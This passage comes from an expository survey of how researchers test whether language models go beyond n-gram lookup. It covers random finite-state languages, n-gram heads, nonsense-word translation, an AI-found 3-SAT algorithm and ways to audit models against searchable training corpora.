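Researchers can also write questions whose answers cannot come from training text. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, generated random artificial languages with three letters. An imaginary machine with three states defines each language. The machine moves from one state to another with each letter and outputs a 0 or 1 depending on the state it reaches. The language model receives a sequence of 30 letters, with the machine's output after each one except the last, and has to predict the last output.

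Here is a shorter example, with a rule that needs only two states. The output is 1 if the number of a's so far is even:

a0 b0 c0 a1 b1 c1 a0 a1 b1 b1 c1 c1 a0 a?

The baseline is an n-gram model that counts only within this prompt. With n = 2, the context is "a", which came before 0 three times and before 1 twice, so the model wrongly predicts 0. With n = 3, the context is "0 a", which came before 1 both times, so it correctly predicts 1. In many three-state languages, two states have the same output, and a short context may not tell them apart.

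In a second task, the prompt has 30 strings that belong to the language, and the model has to complete a new one. The table shows accuracy on both tasks:

| Predictor | Predicting the last output | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
| Search through all three-state machines | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| 6-gram model of the prompt | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 4-gram model of the prompt | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 73.5% |
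| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |

All 25 language models did worse than the 4-gram model at predicting the last output. The 24 models with a score for completing strings also did worse than the 4-gram model on that task. A version of GPT-3.5 has no score there because it gave too many invalid answers. Most of the 25 models were open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The newest was GPT-5, from August 2025.

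These prompts didn't explain where the sequences came from. When told that a three-state machine had produced them, GPT-5 predicted the last output with 96.7% accuracy, as good as the exhaustive search. Its earlier score therefore reflects a failure to recognize the kind of problem, not an inability to solve it. On string completion, GPT-5 reached 87.5% when the prompt described the machine as a house with rooms and portals, about as good as the 3-gram and 4-gram models. These figures come from only 30 languages, so they are uncertain by several percentage points.

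There are only 78,786 three-state languages of this kind, and a few may well appear in training text. That could only have raised the language models' scores, so it doesn't explain why they were low.

Gupta and colleagues also carried out parts of the four-step procedure. They sorted the languages by the smallest n for which an n-gram model got at least 28 of 30 questions right, and found that language models did worse as this n grew. In one language, the output was 1 if the letters, read as 0, 1 and 2, added up to a multiple of three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 93.5% of the questions right when the last few tokens were enough to determine the answer, but only 43.8% of the rest, which is worse than random guessing. The 6-gram model scored 97.3% and 60.7% on the same two groups. It also correctly answered almost all the questions that both Claude and a second language model got right, so very few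 questions would count as ones that only the language models could answer.

Newer work has continued these tests. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) had models continue sequences from a known n-gram process, so researchers could score the continuations against the true probabilities. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models had to use the layout of a line or grid that they could learn only from the prompt. Frontier reasoning models mostly did better than open-weight ones but didn't fully solve the task.

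### Counting within the prompt

A model that learns a new language from its prompt may still be looking up n-grams in that prompt. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained small transformers on random languages defined by machines with 4 to 12 states, then tested them on unseen languages. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language. With enough training, the transformers predicted the next symbol better than n-gram models built from the prompt.

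An n-gram table of the training text would be of little use here because each language has its own rules. Anyone who used only that table as a baseline would conclude that the transformers had gone far beyond lookup.

But the transformers had learned to count n-grams in the prompt. In one model with eight layers, layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, which gave later layers information about the last two tokens together. Layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed the same pair earlier in the prompt, so if the prompt ended in "nh", it attended to whatever had come after previous occurrences of "nh". This is how a 3-gram table works. Akyürek and colleagues call these components n-gram heads.

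A large transformer's predictions were closer to those of a 3-gram model of the prompt than to the true probabilities, with total variation distances of 0.21 and 0.36. The predictions of a small network given only the prompt's 1-gram, 2-gram and 3-gram frequencies were even closer to the transformer's, at 0.16. Much of the transformer's advantage over simple counting may therefore come from learning how to combine the counts.

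An evaluation should therefore include a baseline that searches the prompt, such as Induction-Gram, as well as one that searches the corpus.

On real data, too, a model can beat n-gram counts taken from the prompt. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of synthetic sequences, with no human text. Each sequence was generated by a new random system of equations, so the model could do well only by learning the pattern from the earlier part of the sequence.

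They then gave the model Wikipedia articles in six languages. At first it needed 8 bits to encode each byte, the same as guessing at random. After a million bytes of context, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. An n-gram table of its training data would have been almost useless, since that data contained no words.

Another baseline is PPMd, a compression program that predicts each byte from what followed the same contexts earlier in the file, much like an n-gram model with backoff. The model needed 1.54 bits per byte for source code and 4.18 for audio, while PPMd needed 1.82 and 4.90. For DNA, the model needed 1.94 bits per byte, only slightly less than the 1.99 of a simple 2-gram model.

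This result is hard to compare with those of Gupta and colleagues, because these windows were about half a million bytes long and their prompts had at most about 300 letters. But it suggests that the low scores of general-purpose models on random languages are not due to a limit of neural networks in general.

### Meaning from nonsense words

The "Jabberwocky" tests of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replace most content words with invented ones. Counting within the prompt doesn't help on these tests either, because most of the words in the answer don't appear in the prompt.

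One text was a Reddit post, only a few days old, from someone who wondered whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version as a question about whether MSG was safe to eat. It got the structure right, including the visit to the grocery store, the cautious tasting at home and the conflicting advice online. When the researchers restored one real word, "Netherlands", o3 wrote about Dutch smoked beef from the sandwich-meat shelf, very close to the original.

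They also scored translations of 150 longer passages by how similar their vectors were to those of the originals. They call this a rough measure. A translation with the right topic and structure could score well even with many wrong details, so counting the correct facts in each translation would be useful.

A harder version replaced every content word with "BLANK". From a passage about US law in this form, Gemini 3 Pro worked out that federal law overrides state law and named the right state, Massachusetts. The passage came from a published paper and may have been in the training data. But Gemini's version was about cigarette labels, while the original was about hearing aids. Gemini may have guessed the state from a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules on cigarette advertising, partly because federal law overrode them. We can't tell which explanation is right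 without the training corpus, so the recent posts and articles are better evidence.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also used *The Gostak*, a text adventure game in an invented vocabulary. Players have published dictionaries for it, which may be in the training data, but models without web access failed completely at translating the game's words until they had played it. After ten minutes of play, one model correctly defined "dape" as a command. Comparing a model before and after it receives new information is a good way to separate what it already knew from what it learned in the prompt.

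### Solutions to open problems

New mathematical results are a different kind of evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts, so each additional variable doubles the work. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n. It also solves the harder problem of counting how many settings satisfy all the conditions.

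An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The proof has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

The model could not have copied this result from earlier text, because the problem was open and a published solution would already have refuted the hypothesis. Nobody compared the output with an n-gram table, and a comparison might have shown nothing unusual. The proof was new in how its steps fit together, but mathematical writing is full of standard phrases and notation, so even a new proof can consist largely of n-grams already in the corpus.

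The model probably also relied heavily on what it had learned from its training text. The paper cites 92 earlier works, and human mathematicians build on published work too. So although the result shows that the model went beyond lookup, we can't tell from it what share of the model's work did. We also can't estimate a success rate from a single success, whereas the four-step procedure measures accuracy over a set of questions.

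The computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. He called this "a dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Models with searchable corpora

The main practical limit on the four-step procedure is that the strongest models' training data is secret. Outsiders can't build a lookup table from that data or establish that a question has no match in it, though they can still test these models with invented languages, text written on the day of the test, or n-gram models of the prompt.

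Researchers sometimes use a public substitute for a model's training data. McCoy and colleagues counted shift ciphers in the web corpus C4 and used GPT-2 to estimate how likely each sentence was. This works for large differences in frequency, since rot-13 is probably much more common than a shift of 12 in any large web corpus. It doesn't work for individual questions, because a question missing from C4 may still be in GPT-4's training data.

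Open models used to be too weak for many tests. McCoy and colleagues also tried an early OLMo model, which has a public corpus, but it scored 0% on most of their tasks, so there was no accuracy to compare.

Researchers have since tested stronger open models: SmolLM2 (Davydov and colleagues, 2025), the Hubble models (Wei and colleagues, 2025), the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 (Cooper and colleagues, 2026) and Olmo 3 (Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026). Each study did something close to one part of the procedure, but none also ran an n-gram baseline on the same questions and counted those that only the model got right.

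Olmo 3 would be a good model to test against a lookup baseline, because its pretraining and post-training data are both public. The results might not apply to the strongest commercial models, though, which can solve problems that Olmo 3 can't.

The developers of those models have the training data, so they could index it with infini-gram and run the procedure themselves. They could publish the counts of matched and unmatched questions for each benchmark without releasing the text. Outsiders would have to trust the counts unless an independent auditor could repeat the search on the same corpus.
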